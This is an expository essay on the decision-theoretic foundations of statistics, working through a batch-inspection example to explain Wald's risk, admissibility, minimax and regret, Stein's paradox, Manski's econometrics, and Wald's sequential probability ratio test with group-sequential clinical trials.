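# Decision-theoretic foundations of statistics and their weak hold on statistical practice

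## The statistical problem as a decision: loss, risk and priors

Statistical decision theory treats data analysis as a choice among actions whose consequences depend on facts the analyst does not know. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave the theory a general form in work from 1939 to 1950. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had argued by 1937 that a reasonable person's uncertainty takes the form of probabilities, and the American statistician Leonard Savage tried in 1954 to combine this idea with Wald's theory. All three hoped to base statistics on an account of rational conduct under uncertainty. Statisticians already had working methods by then, many from Ronald Fisher and from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and economists still dispute how those methods relate to the theory.

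### A batch to accept or reject

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a large batch of machine parts. She knows the batch is either good, with 10% of its parts defective, or bad, with 40% defective. She inspects two parts drawn at random before deciding.

The state of the world is whether the batch is good or bad, the actions are to accept or reject it, and the data are the number of defective parts among the two inspected. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible set of data, so a buyer who has adopted one knows before the inspection what she will do in each case. With three possible results and two actions, there are eight rules. Two of them ignore the data, and one perversely accepts the batch only if both parts are defective.

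| Defective parts found | Probability if the batch is good | Probability if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Each column gives the probabilities of the data for one fixed state, and it sums to one. Each row gives the probability of one result under each state. Once the buyer has her result, the two numbers in its row form the likelihood function. After one defective part, the likelihood is 0.18 for a good batch and 0.48 for a bad one, a ratio of 3 to 8. These are not the probabilities that the batch is good or bad, and they need not sum to one. Neyman and Pearson (1928) made the same distinction between two approaches. A statistician can start from a population and ask how probable such a sample would be, or start from the sample and ask how probable it is that the sample came from this population. They thought the first approach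 was more customary.

### Significance tests and error rates

Fisher's test of significance uses only one column of the table. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), reprinted from his 1935 book on experimental design, explains the test through a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone without this ability would sort them all correctly about once in 70 trials. The null hypothesis is that she has no such ability, and a perfect score counts as significant evidence against it. One mistake in each group does not, because she would do at least that well by chance in 17 cases out of 70. Fisher held that an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but can never prove it.

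The usual threshold for significance is a probability of one in twenty. Fisher (1925) chose it because it was "convenient", and he gave the same reason in the tea chapter. If the buyer makes "the batch is good" her null hypothesis and uses this threshold, two defective parts are significant, because a good batch yields two in only 1% of inspections. One defective part is not, because a good batch yields at least one in 19% of inspections. The calculation does not use the figure of 40% for a bad batch.

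Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They proposed that statisticians could instead look for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom lead to error in the long run. If the hypothesis under test is that a batch is good, the buyer makes a Type I error when she rejects a good batch and a Type II error when she accepts a bad one. If she rejects only when she finds two defective parts, her Type I error rate is 0.01 and her Type II error rate is 0.84; if she rejects when she finds any defective part, the rates are 0.19 and 0.36.

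Neyman and Pearson held that mathematical theory could show how to control and minimize the two risks of error, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance them. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views.

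In his referee's report (1932), Fisher recommended the paper to the Royal Society as a considerable advance, but he did not adopt its central idea. He wrote in his chapter on the tea-tasting experiment that an error of the second kind has no meaning for a simple test of significance, because the only expectations available in such a test are those that follow from the null hypothesis.

In 1938 Neyman coined the term "inductive behaviour" as a rival to "inductive inference". Savage (1958), in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, a lecture to mathematicians, described this as part of one of the most important trends of the preceding few decades, a shift from the problem of what to say or believe under uncertainty to the problem of what to do. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, described the task as finding rules for adjusting actions to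 observations that achieve the highest measure of success, and added that what counts as success is subjective and lies outside mathematics. He meant this to cover pure science as well as commerce, but Fisher rejected its extension to science.

### Loss, risk, prior and posterior

A loss function assigns a number to how bad each action is in each state of the world, a judgement that Neyman and Pearson left to the investigator. Suppose a buyer loses 10 units by accepting a bad batch, 5 by rejecting a good one, and nothing by taking the right action.

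The risk of a decision rule, in Wald's sense, is its average loss over repeated data, computed separately for each state. If θ stands for the state, x for the data, δ for the rule and L for the loss, then

R(θ, δ) = Σ L(θ, δ(x)) · P(x | θ),

where the sum runs over all possible data. Take the rule "accept only if both parts are sound". With a good batch the buyer wrongly rejects 19% of the time, so the risk is 0.19 × 5 = 0.95. With a bad batch she wrongly accepts 36% of the time, and the risk is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6. If every mistake cost exactly one unit, the two risks would simply be the error rates of Neyman and Pearson. A rule's risk here is a pair of numbers, and since one rule may do better on good batches and another on bad ones, ranking them takes a further principle.

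One such principle uses a prior, the probabilities assigned to the states before the data are seen. Suppose the buyer puts the prior probability of a good batch at 0.8. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the data are seen, by multiplying each state's prior probability by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of the products. After one defective part, the products are 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144 for good and 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096 for bad, so the posterior probability of a good batch is 0.144 / 0.240 = 0.6. The batch is still probably good, even though the likelihood favours "bad" by 8 to 3.

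She should still reject the batch, because accepting it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3. If both parts are sound, the posterior for "good" is 0.9 and she should accept. If both are defective, it is 0.2 and she should reject. Her Bayes procedure, the rule that minimizes risk averaged over her prior, is therefore "accept only if both parts are sound". Its average risk is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1.48. A significance test at the 5% level, which takes no account of her losses or her prior, would have led her to keep the batch after a single defective part.

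This last calculation depends on the 0.8. Hardly anyone would object to that figure if it were the proportion of the supplier's earlier batches that were good, but most statisticians of the time would have refused to use it if it were only the buyer's opinion. Savage recalled that those in the statistical renaissance of the second quarter of the century held as a creed that probabilities measure only special uncertainties, such as those of gambling apparatus, and that other uncertainties need some other treatment. This creed, he said, meant giving up the classical framework for inference that earlier writers had built on Bayes' theorem. Frequentists of the period judged a procedure by how often it errs over repeated use, so they needed no prior.

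### What Wald, de Finetti and Savage promised

Wald promised one theory that would contain tests and estimates as special cases. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he wanted to free statistical theory from two restrictions: it had assumed that an experiment takes place in a single stage, and it had dealt only with testing and estimation. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald allowed any set of actions and any number of stages, and he included the cost of observation in the risk. He used priors as mathematical tools and did not ask anyone to believe in them. For cases where no prior exists or is known, he rather tentatively offered the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst risk over all states. He acknowledged in 1950 that explicit solutions existed only for a relatively small number of special cases.

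De Finetti's theory offered a probability for every uncertain event. In a 1949 abstract that Giocoli quotes, Savage summarized it as showing that, under plausible assumptions about how a reasonable person behaves under uncertainty, she attaches numbers to events and these numbers obey the mathematics of probability. An observer could in principle measure them from her choices. On this view the buyer can give a good batch a prior probability of 0.8 without any record of earlier deliveries. A colleague who starts from 0.5 makes no mistake either, though after one defective part he will put the probability at only 0.27 and she will put it at 0.6. The theory is attractive for statistics because it always supplies a prior for Bayes' theorem. But Savage noted that it gave no reason to randomize deliberately, as Fisher did with the order of his teacups, although modern statisticians regarded randomization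 as essential.

Savage promised to unite the two and to give ordinary statistics a better foundation. The early chapters of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, reissued in 1972) start from axioms about a person's preferences and derive a probability function and a utility function, which measures how much the person values each consequence. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if to maximize expected utility. The later chapters were meant to show that the standard frequentist techniques make sense for such a person. Savage wrote in 1962 that he had expected only a better justification of statistics as people then taught and practised it. Giocoli recounts how this second part of the plan failed. By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and in the 1972 preface he conceded that he had not found the justification he had promised.

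### What it means to have a hold on practice

Researchers can follow a theory in three ways, and how we judge these promises depends on which we mean. They can compute with it, as the buyer does when she writes down her losses and derives her rule. They can follow habit or convention and use methods that someone else can later justify by the theory. Or they can borrow only its vocabulary, talking about loss and risk without using either to decide what to do.

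Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, a review for economists, give the best worked example of justifying a procedure after the fact. A researcher running a randomized trial of a policy tests for an effect at the 5% level and picks a sample large enough to give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect she cares about. Her procedure turns out to be the minimax rule for a loss function that assigns a loss of 1 to a false claim of an effect and 1/4 to a missed effect. She never chose that ratio, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that researchers adopt the conventional 5% and 80% without much discussion.

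We can learn little about anyone's values from such a justification, because the ratio it requires depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss grows with the welfare lost through a wrong policy choice. Under a close relative of the minimax criterion, the same 5% cut-off is then best only if losses from adopting an inferior policy weigh 102.4 times as heavily as losses from passing over a better one. Ratios of 4 and 102.4 can both justify the habit of using this cut-off, so the habit is poor evidence that researchers hold either.

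For the looser kind of influence, Armstrong and colleagues quote the statistician Lawrence Brown, who found the "spirit of decision theory" to be "pervasive in contemporary statistical research". He pointed out that researchers routinely check the error rates of proposed tests, or simulate the bias and variance of proposed estimators. This is a borderline case, because researchers who work out how a procedure performs in each state are using Wald's concept of risk, but they can do so without adopting any criterion for choosing between procedures, and often nobody asks whether the loss fits the problem at hand.

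In the same review, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two complaints that critics tend to confuse. The first is that a practice has no known decision-theoretic motivation, and the second is that its well-established motivation is unsatisfactory for some stated reason. The economist Charles Manski wrote in 2021 that econometrics "did not embrace statistical decision theory", which can sound like the first complaint. Armstrong and colleagues reject that complaint for hypothesis tests, estimation and preanalysis plans, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data. They point out that Wald himself treated Neyman and Pearson's tests as a special case of his theory. They take no strong stand on whether the established motivations are good enough.

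Their rebuttal seems right, but it justifies methods only after the fact. A researcher can use a test that Wald's theory covers without ever having written down a loss or heard of Wald. Whether people compute with the theory is a historical question, which a proof that their methods fit it cannot answer.

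## Wald's theory: comparing procedures by their risk

Wald proposed judging a decision rule entirely by its risk in each state of the world. His theory is largely about how far a statistician can narrow the choice of rules before she has to say which states matter more.

### Domination and admissibility

One rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Wald called such a rule "uniformly better". In his example, a statistician has nine measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one and must decide whether the true mean is below zero. She could use the sign of their average or the sign of their median. If the true mean is 0.5, she errs about 7% of the time with the average and 11% with the median. The average does at least as well for every other true mean, so it dominates the median.

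A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the advice to avoid dominated options as nearly universally accepted. But the advice leaves more undecided than one might hope, as a smaller version of the batch problem shows. The buyer now inspects a single part. As before, 10% of the parts in a good batch are defective and 40% in a bad one, and she loses 10 units if she accepts a bad batch. She now loses 4 if she rejects a good one.

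| Decision rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
| Reject only if the part is defective | 0.4 | 6 |
| Always reject | 4 | 0 |
| Reject only if the part is sound | 3.6 | 4 |

In the second row, for instance, the risks are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 10 = 6.

None of the other rules in the table dominates rejecting only if the part is sound, although that rule looks perverse. Always rejecting comes closest, but its risk with a good batch is 4 instead of 3.6. The buyer can do better than the perverse rule by tossing a coin before the inspection. On heads she rejects only if the part is defective, and on tails she always rejects. Her risks are then 2.2 and 3, both lower than those of the perverse rule. Wald's theory allows such mixtures, so a rule is admissible only if none of them dominates it. The other three rules in the table are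 admissible.

### Bayes procedures and the minimax rule

Suppose the buyer's prior probability of a bad batch is w. Her average risk is 10w if she always accepts, 0.4 + 5.6w if she rejects only when the inspected part is defective, and 4 − 4w if she always rejects. Always accepting is best when w is below 1/11, following the inspection is best between 1/11 and 3/8, and always rejecting is best above 3/8. No prior makes the perverse rule optimal. At each switching point two rules tie, and any mixture of the two is also a Bayes procedure.

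Without a prior, the buyer might choose the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. If she cannot randomize, she should always reject the batch, which has a worst-case risk of 4. If she can, she should reject the batch regardless of the part with probability 7/12, and otherwise reject it only if the part is defective. Her risk is then 2.5 in both states.

No rule has a worst risk below 2.5. Under the prior with w = 3/8, the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve is 2.5, and a rule's worst risk is never smaller than its average risk. Wald called such a prior least favorable because it makes the lowest attainable average risk as high as possible. He pointed out that one can often find a minimax rule by looking for a prior whose Bayes procedure has a worst risk equal to its average risk.

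Wald took the idea from John von Neumann's theory of games. The statistician chooses a rule, an opponent called Nature chooses the state, and the statistician bears the resulting risk. In a passage quoted by Giocoli, Wald admitted that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximize the risk. But since the statistician does not know Nature's choice, he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did.

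### The complete class theorem

A class of decision rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so a statistician loses nothing by considering only rules in the class. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) worked with a slightly weaker property, which requires only that the rule inside the class have risk no higher than the outside rule's in every state.

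The theorem is easiest to state exactly for finitely many states θ₁, …, θₖ. Each rule δ, mixtures included, corresponds to a point (R(θ₁, δ), …, R(θₖ, δ)), and these points form the risk set. Suppose the risk set is bounded from below, meaning that no risk falls below some fixed number, and closed from below, meaning that it contains every point on its lower boundary. Then the Bayes procedures form a complete class, and the admissible Bayes procedures form the smallest complete class. Every admissible rule is therefore a Bayes procedure for at least one prior. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated the case of finitely many possible distributions and decisions in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*.

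The proof is geometric. Suppose an admissible rule has risk point r, and let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r in every coordinate. No rule has its risk point in Q, since such a rule would dominate the admissible one. Both Q and the risk set are convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. The risk set is convex because mixing two rules averages their risks.

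A flat surface, or hyperplane, separates any two convex sets with no point in common. So there are weights p₁, …, pₖ, not all zero, for which the sum p₁y₁ + … + pₖyₖ is never larger at a point of Q than at a point of the risk set. None of the weights can be negative, because the coordinates of points in Q decrease without limit and a negative weight would make the sum arbitrarily large. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a set of probabilities, or a prior. Since points of Q lie arbitrarily close to r, the weighted sum at r is no larger than anywhere in the risk set. This sum is the average risk under the prior, so the admissible rule is a Bayes procedure for that prior.

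A rule that is not a Bayes procedure cannot be admissible, and the two conditions on the risk set ensure that some admissible rule dominates it. Without these conditions, there might be only an endless series of better and better rules.

For the buyer, the flat surface is a line. Every rule open to her satisfies

(5/8) · R(good) + (3/8) · R(bad) ≥ 2.5,

with equality for "reject only if defective", for "always reject" and for all mixtures of the two. The coefficients are the prior at which she is indifferent between them.

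When there are infinitely many states, such as all possible values of a mean, the weights that separate the two sets may not form a probability distribution. Wald therefore widened the class to include rules that are Bayes "in the wide sense", meaning that the gap between a rule's average risk and the lowest attainable approaches zero along some sequence of priors. These rules form a complete class under very general conditions, and under further restrictions the ordinary Bayes rules alone are enough.

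The wider class is needed, for example, when a statistician estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation one from a single reading and the loss is the squared error. If she simply reports the reading, her risk is 1 whatever the mean is. Under a normal prior with mean zero and variance v, the lowest possible average risk is v/(1 + v), so hers is higher by 1/(1 + v). This difference is 0.01 when v is 99 and shrinks toward zero as v grows, but no prior eliminates it, so her estimate is Bayes only in the wide sense.

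### What the theorem leaves open

An admissible rule can still be foolish. Suppose a statistician estimates every mean as 7 without looking at the data. Her risk is zero if the mean is 7, while any estimate that varies with the data has positive risk there. So no other rule dominates hers, which is a Bayes procedure for someone certain that the mean is 7. The buyer who always accepts has an admissible rule for the same reason. The theorem therefore narrows the choice to Bayes procedures but gives no reason to prefer a sensible prior to a silly one.

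A person can use an admissible rule without holding the matching prior. The buyer might reject batches with a defective part because her firm's manual requires it. Her conduct would fit any prior probability of a bad batch between 1/11 and 3/8. It would also fit other losses. If the loss from accepting a bad batch were 20 units instead of 10, the range would be 1/21 to 3/13. An observer cannot infer her beliefs from her rule, and she may never have formed a belief about the batch.

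Wald used priors only as mathematical tools. He gave no premises about rational belief or preference, which are needed to conclude that the buyer should have a prior.

### Pessimism and regret

The minimax rule avoids priors but can give absurd results. Suppose a bad batch delays the arrival of good parts, which adds 10 units to the buyer's cost whether she accepts or rejects it. Rejecting a bad batch then costs 10 and accepting it costs 20, while the costs for a good batch are unchanged. If she always rejects, her worst risk is 10. Any rule that sometimes accepts a bad batch has a higher risk in the bad state, so the minimax rule is to reject every batch, even if she can inspect a thousand parts at no cost and finds them all sound.

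Savage raised this objection in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. He called the criterion "ultrapessimistic", as Manski reports, because in some cases a person who follows it would act as if in complete ignorance, however much relevant evidence she had. Savage proposed counting as loss only the amount by which an action falls short of the best action in the same state, which is now called regret. The buyer's late delivery adds 10 to the loss in the bad state under either action, so it doesn't affect her regrets, which equal the losses she started with. If she minimizes her largest regret, she returns to the mixture with weights 5/12 and 7/12, and the inspection matters again.

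According to Giocoli, Savage thought Wald had failed to distinguish the two ways of measuring loss. The two agree only if the right action has zero loss in every state. Armstrong and colleagues note that this condition holds for the usual losses in hypothesis testing and estimation, so the choice between minimax risk and minimax regret makes no difference there.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that a person who minimizes her largest regret may switch between two options when a third is added, even if she does not want the third. He thought no reasonable criterion would allow this. Suppose option A pays 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and option B pays 7 and 4. The largest regret is 7 for A and 6 for B, so if she must choose one outright, she takes B. Now add option C, which pays −5 and 13. The best payoff in the second state rises to 13, and the largest regrets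 become 7 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C, so she switches to A.

Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own intuition, and that the switch matters only if it reduces someone's welfare. When a single rule minimizes the largest regret, no other rule dominates it. This seems a fair defence of minimizing regret against the charge that it wastes welfare. But the preference for A over B still depends on which other options are available, so the defence does not answer a reader who shares Chernoff's intuition. According to Giocoli, Savage replied instead that when a group with differing opinions has to act together, a new option can reasonably change the compromise.

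### Stein's paradox

Charles Stein, whom Wald thanked for reading his manuscript, proved in 1956 that one of the most natural estimates in statistics is inadmissible. Suppose a statistician estimates several unrelated quantities from one reading of each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. Her loss is the sum of the squared errors in her estimates. The natural choice is to use the readings themselves as the estimates. This is admissible for one or two quantities, but for three or more another rule dominates it.

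Willard James and Stein published an explicit rule of this kind in 1961. For k quantities, the rule multiplies each reading by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squares of the readings. With six readings of 2, 1, −1, 3, 0 and 1, S is 16 and the multiplier is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, so the estimates are 1.5, 0.75, −0.75, 2.25, 0 and 0.75.

The total risk of reporting the six readings unchanged is 6, whatever the true values are. With the James–Stein estimator, it is 2 if all six true values are zero, about 4.2 if each is 1, and about 5.7 if each is 3. It rises toward 6 as the true values move further from zero, but always stays below 6.

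The gain arises because errors in the readings make S exceed the sum of the squares of the true values by six on average. Taken together, the readings lie too far from zero, and shrinking them corrects for this. The statistician can shrink toward any point she fixes in advance, not just zero.

People find the result paradoxical because the quantities can be unrelated. One might be the weight of a parcel and another the brightness of a star, each in units that make its standard error one. The improvement is in the total error, and individual estimates can get worse. If one true value is very large and the rest are zero, the estimate of the large one is worse on average, but the improvement in the others more than offsets this. Someone who cares only about the star has no reason to shrink its reading because of the parcel. The case for the James–Stein estimator therefore depends on a loss function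 that adds the errors together, and whether that loss function is appropriate depends on the statistician's purpose.

Stein's result also shows that a rule can belong to Wald's wider class and still be inadmissible, since the unadjusted readings are Bayes in the wide sense for any number of quantities. They are also minimax, with a worst risk of 6 for six quantities, so a minimax rule can be inadmissible too. The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. If S is below 4 in the example, the multiplier is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate, and the statistician lowers her risk by setting the multiplier to zero in those cases.

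### Manski's case for a revival

Economists learned of this theory early. Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who hiked with Wald during the war, published an influential thesis on econometric method in 1944. As Manski recounts, Haavelmo suggested that forecasters discard inadmissible prediction rules and choose the minimax rule from the rest. He then warned of "considerable mathematical problems and heavy algebra" and sketched an easier method, in which the forecaster estimates the parameters of a model and acts as if the estimates were correct.

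Manski calls this as-if optimization and regards it as the common practice in econometrics. Econometricians usually defend it by showing that, if the model is right, the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows. He wants them to compute how well the resulting decisions turn out in samples of realistic size, for every state they consider possible, including states where the model is wrong.

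He objects that Neyman and Pearson's tests limit the probability of an error without regard to its size. The regret of choosing between two treatments is the probability of picking the worse one multiplied by how much worse it is. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated this regret for a trial with 145 patients on each treatment, in which every patient either recovers or does not. If a doctor adopts whichever treatment had more successes, her expected success rate falls short of the better treatment's by at most about 1 percentage point. If she follows a conventional test at the 5% level, the shortfall can reach 5 points.

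This comparison favours adopting the more successful treatment partly because it uses maximum regret as the criterion, and that rule minimizes maximum regret in such a trial. Wald himself observed that it may be desirable to cap one kind of error when that error can kill people and the other can only lose money, and he left room for such caps in his theory.

Outside randomized trials, the method can lead to surprising advice. Manski and Daniel Nagin had data on young male offenders in Utah, of whom judges had confined 11%. Over the next two years, 23% of those confined committed no new offence, against 41% of the rest. The raw difference favours confining no one, but the judges did not sentence at random, and Manski assumes nothing about how each offender would have fared under the other sentence. The largest possible regret is then 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one,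 so the criterion favours confinement. This is mainly because nobody knows how the 89% who stayed free would have behaved after confinement, and the calculation allows for the possibility that all of them would have committed no new offence. Someone with even modest knowledge of criminology could reasonably reject that possibility, and the recommendation might then change.

Manski gives two tentative reasons why Wald's approach had largely stopped developing by the 1970s. Many statisticians and econometricians came to see their aim as scientific understanding and lost interest in decisions. The mathematics was also hard. To find a minimax-regret rule, one has to average over all possible samples, then search all states for the largest regret, and then search all rules for the one that makes it smallest. Computers can now do much of this by simulation, and Manski names better computation as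 the main task ahead. But a planner must still specify the possible states and the measure of welfare. Manski grants that both are subjective and that, as far as he knows, Wald never discussed how a planner would arrive at them.

The revival is small so far. In a revised draft of *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2020) credited "a small group of other econometricians" with recent contributions on treatment choice, prediction and the estimation of linear models.

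Armstrong and colleagues treat Manski's criticism as a dispute about which loss function to use. They show that the usual estimate of a treatment's effect, the difference between the two group averages, is already minimax for any loss that grows with the size of the error and treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Under Manski's symmetric measure of welfare, adopting the treatment with the better average amounts to a hypothesis test at the 50% level. On this view, Manski and those who test at the 5% level disagree about how much worse it is to adopt an inferior new treatment than to miss a better one.

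## Sequential testing: the part of Wald's theory that practice adopted

A sequential test lets the experimenter decide after each observation whether to stop or collect more data. Wald devised the best-known one during the Second World War, several years before he finished his general theory. Tests derived from it are now routine in drug trials and website experiments.

### A captain's complaint

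In early 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that ordnance tests used too many shells. Wallis directed research at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime unit at Columbia University whose members included Wald, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman. Standard methods fixed the number of rounds in advance. According to Giocoli, Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance expert would often see after a few thousand or even a few hundred rounds that a new method was obviously better or worse. He wanted a rule for stopping early. Accounts differ on what he was testing. Giocoli describes a comparison of ways to fire naval shells, while *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) describes anti-aircraft fire at an approaching dive bomber.

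Factory inspectors already had a simple version of such a rule. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed taking a small first sample from a batch of goods and a second one only if the first was inconclusive. Wallis and Friedman conjectured that this idea could be extended to a test that would be slightly inefficient if it ran to full length but would usually end much sooner.

Wallis and Friedman soon doubted that they could work out the mathematics quickly enough. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces parts of a letter in which Wallis described what happened next. Friedman thought the idea might be bigger than any either of them would have again, and both knew they might get no credit if they gave it away. They took it to Wald anyway, but he was not enthusiastic. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical but that he expected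 such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in April 1943. He later explained that the National Defense Research Committee kept it secret because it saved so many observations and was so simple to use that the committee wanted it "out of the reach of the enemy" for a time. The Statistical Research Group's *Sequential tests of statistical significance* (1944) was a restricted ten-page memorandum. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

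### How the test works

Suppose the buyer again wants to know whether 10% or 40% of the parts in a batch are defective. She wants to reject at most 5% of good batches (α = 0.05) and accept at most 10% of bad ones (β = 0.10). She starts with the number 1 and inspects one part at a time. After each part she multiplies the number by the likelihood ratio, the probability of that result in a bad batch divided by its probability in a good one. A defective part multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4 and a sound part by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

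She rejects the batch once the product reaches (1 − β)/α = 18, accepts it once the product falls to β/(1 − α) ≈ 0.105, and otherwise inspects another part. Three defective parts in a row raise the product to 64, so she rejects the batch. Five sound parts in a row lower it only to 0.132, but a sixth lowers it to 0.088, so she accepts the batch.

MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove that these limits roughly control the error rates. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one, so the total probability of rejecting a bad batch is at least 18 times that of rejecting a good one. Because no probability can exceed 1, the probability of rejecting a good batch is at most 1/18, or 5.6%. The same reasoning caps the Type II error rate at 10.5%. The buyer does not need to work out how the product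 of likelihood ratios is distributed.

Wald also found an approximation for the average number of inspections. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25, and each inspection adds a step to the total. The average final total equals the average step times the average number of steps. If the batch is good, the total ends on average near 0.05 × 2.89 − 0.95 × 2.25 = −1.99, and the average step is −0.226, so she needs about 9 inspections on average. If the batch is bad, she needs about 8. The smallest fixed sample that meets both error limits is 18 parts, with rejection if 5 or more are defective.

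This approximation ignores overshoot by assuming that the product lands exactly on a limit. Three defective parts take the product to 64, far past the limit of 18. Counting all possible sequences gives averages of about 9.8 inspections for a good batch and 9.5 for a bad one, with error rates of 3% and 9%. The test still saves nearly half the inspections. *Improving the (Approximate) Sequential Probability Ratio Test by Avoiding Overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) modifies the multipliers to recover part of what is lost to overshoot.

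An average can also mislead someone planning a budget, because about one batch in ten needs more than 18 inspections and the rule sets no maximum. Wojton and colleagues report that the US military's handbook on reliability testing, which includes Wald's test, therefore tells planners to cap the length of a test and to schedule for the cap.

### Why the test is optimal, and why it needs no prior

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The result is surprisingly strong because it rules out even a test that needs fewer observations on good batches but more on bad ones.

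The theorem mentions no losses or priors, but its proof uses both. MIT's *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) sets up an auxiliary problem in which each inspection has a cost, each kind of mistake has a loss, and the buyer has a prior. She should stop once her posterior is so close to 0 or 1 that another inspection isn't worth its cost. Her posterior depends on the data only through the product of likelihood ratios, so her Bayes procedure is a sequential probability ratio test. Conversely, for any upper limit above 1 and lower limit below 1, there are a cost, a pair of losses and a prior that make the test with those limits the Bayes procedure, and the prior can be as close to certainty as one likes.

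A rival test whose error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test also has no higher average loss. Wald's test minimizes the sum of average loss and average inspection cost, so the rival's average inspection cost cannot be lower. These averages use the prior to weight good and bad batches. If we choose priors ever closer to certainty that the batch is good, the average inspection cost comes to depend on good batches alone, so the rival cannot need fewer inspections for them on average. Priors ever closer to certainty that the batch is bad give the same result for bad batches.

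Giocoli writes that Wald founded the test explicitly on Bayes's rule and that it required the experimenter to update a prior, but then adds that Wald proved it could work without one. The first part of this description is wrong about the test itself, which uses two likelihoods and two limits but no prior. The buyer with a prior of 0.8 for a good batch and her colleague with a prior of 0.5 would run it the same way. When the product is exactly 18, her posterior for "good" is 0.18 and his is 0.05, but both reject the batch.

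The theorem covers only the two hypotheses in the test. Suppose a statistician is deciding between two values of a normal mean, with both error rates at 0.5%, and the true mean is halfway between the two values. If we ignore overshoot, Wald's test then takes about 6% more observations on average than the fixed-sample test.

### Group-sequential trials

Doctors running a trial can rarely analyse the results after every patient, so they look a few times as the data accumulate. An ordinary 5% test at each look would give too many false positives. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that with five equally spaced looks the Type I error rate rises to 14%.

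Stuart Pocock proposed a remedy in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed another in 1979. Both keep the overall Type I error rate at 5% by requiring smaller p-values. A p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
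| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial with 90% power that runs to the end needs about 21% more patients than one with a single analysis. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the increase is under 3%, and the final threshold is close to the usual 0.05. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to spread the 5% false-positive rate over analyses whose number and timing are not fixed in advance, which suits committees whose meeting schedules may change.

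Moderna used boundaries of the O'Brien–Fleming type in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, which Baden, El Sahly and colleagues (2021) reported in *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*. The plan called for a final analysis after 151 cases, with interim analyses at about a third and two-thirds of that number. By the first interim analysis there had been 95 cases, only 5 of them in vaccinated participants, and the result crossed the boundary.

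### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A company that tests two versions of a web page can watch the results continuously, and its staff may stop the test whenever they like what they see. If they use an ordinary 5% test and wait long enough, they will eventually find a significant difference even when the two versions perform equally well. Group-sequential boundaries don't fully solve this problem, because they require a limit on how long the experiment can run.

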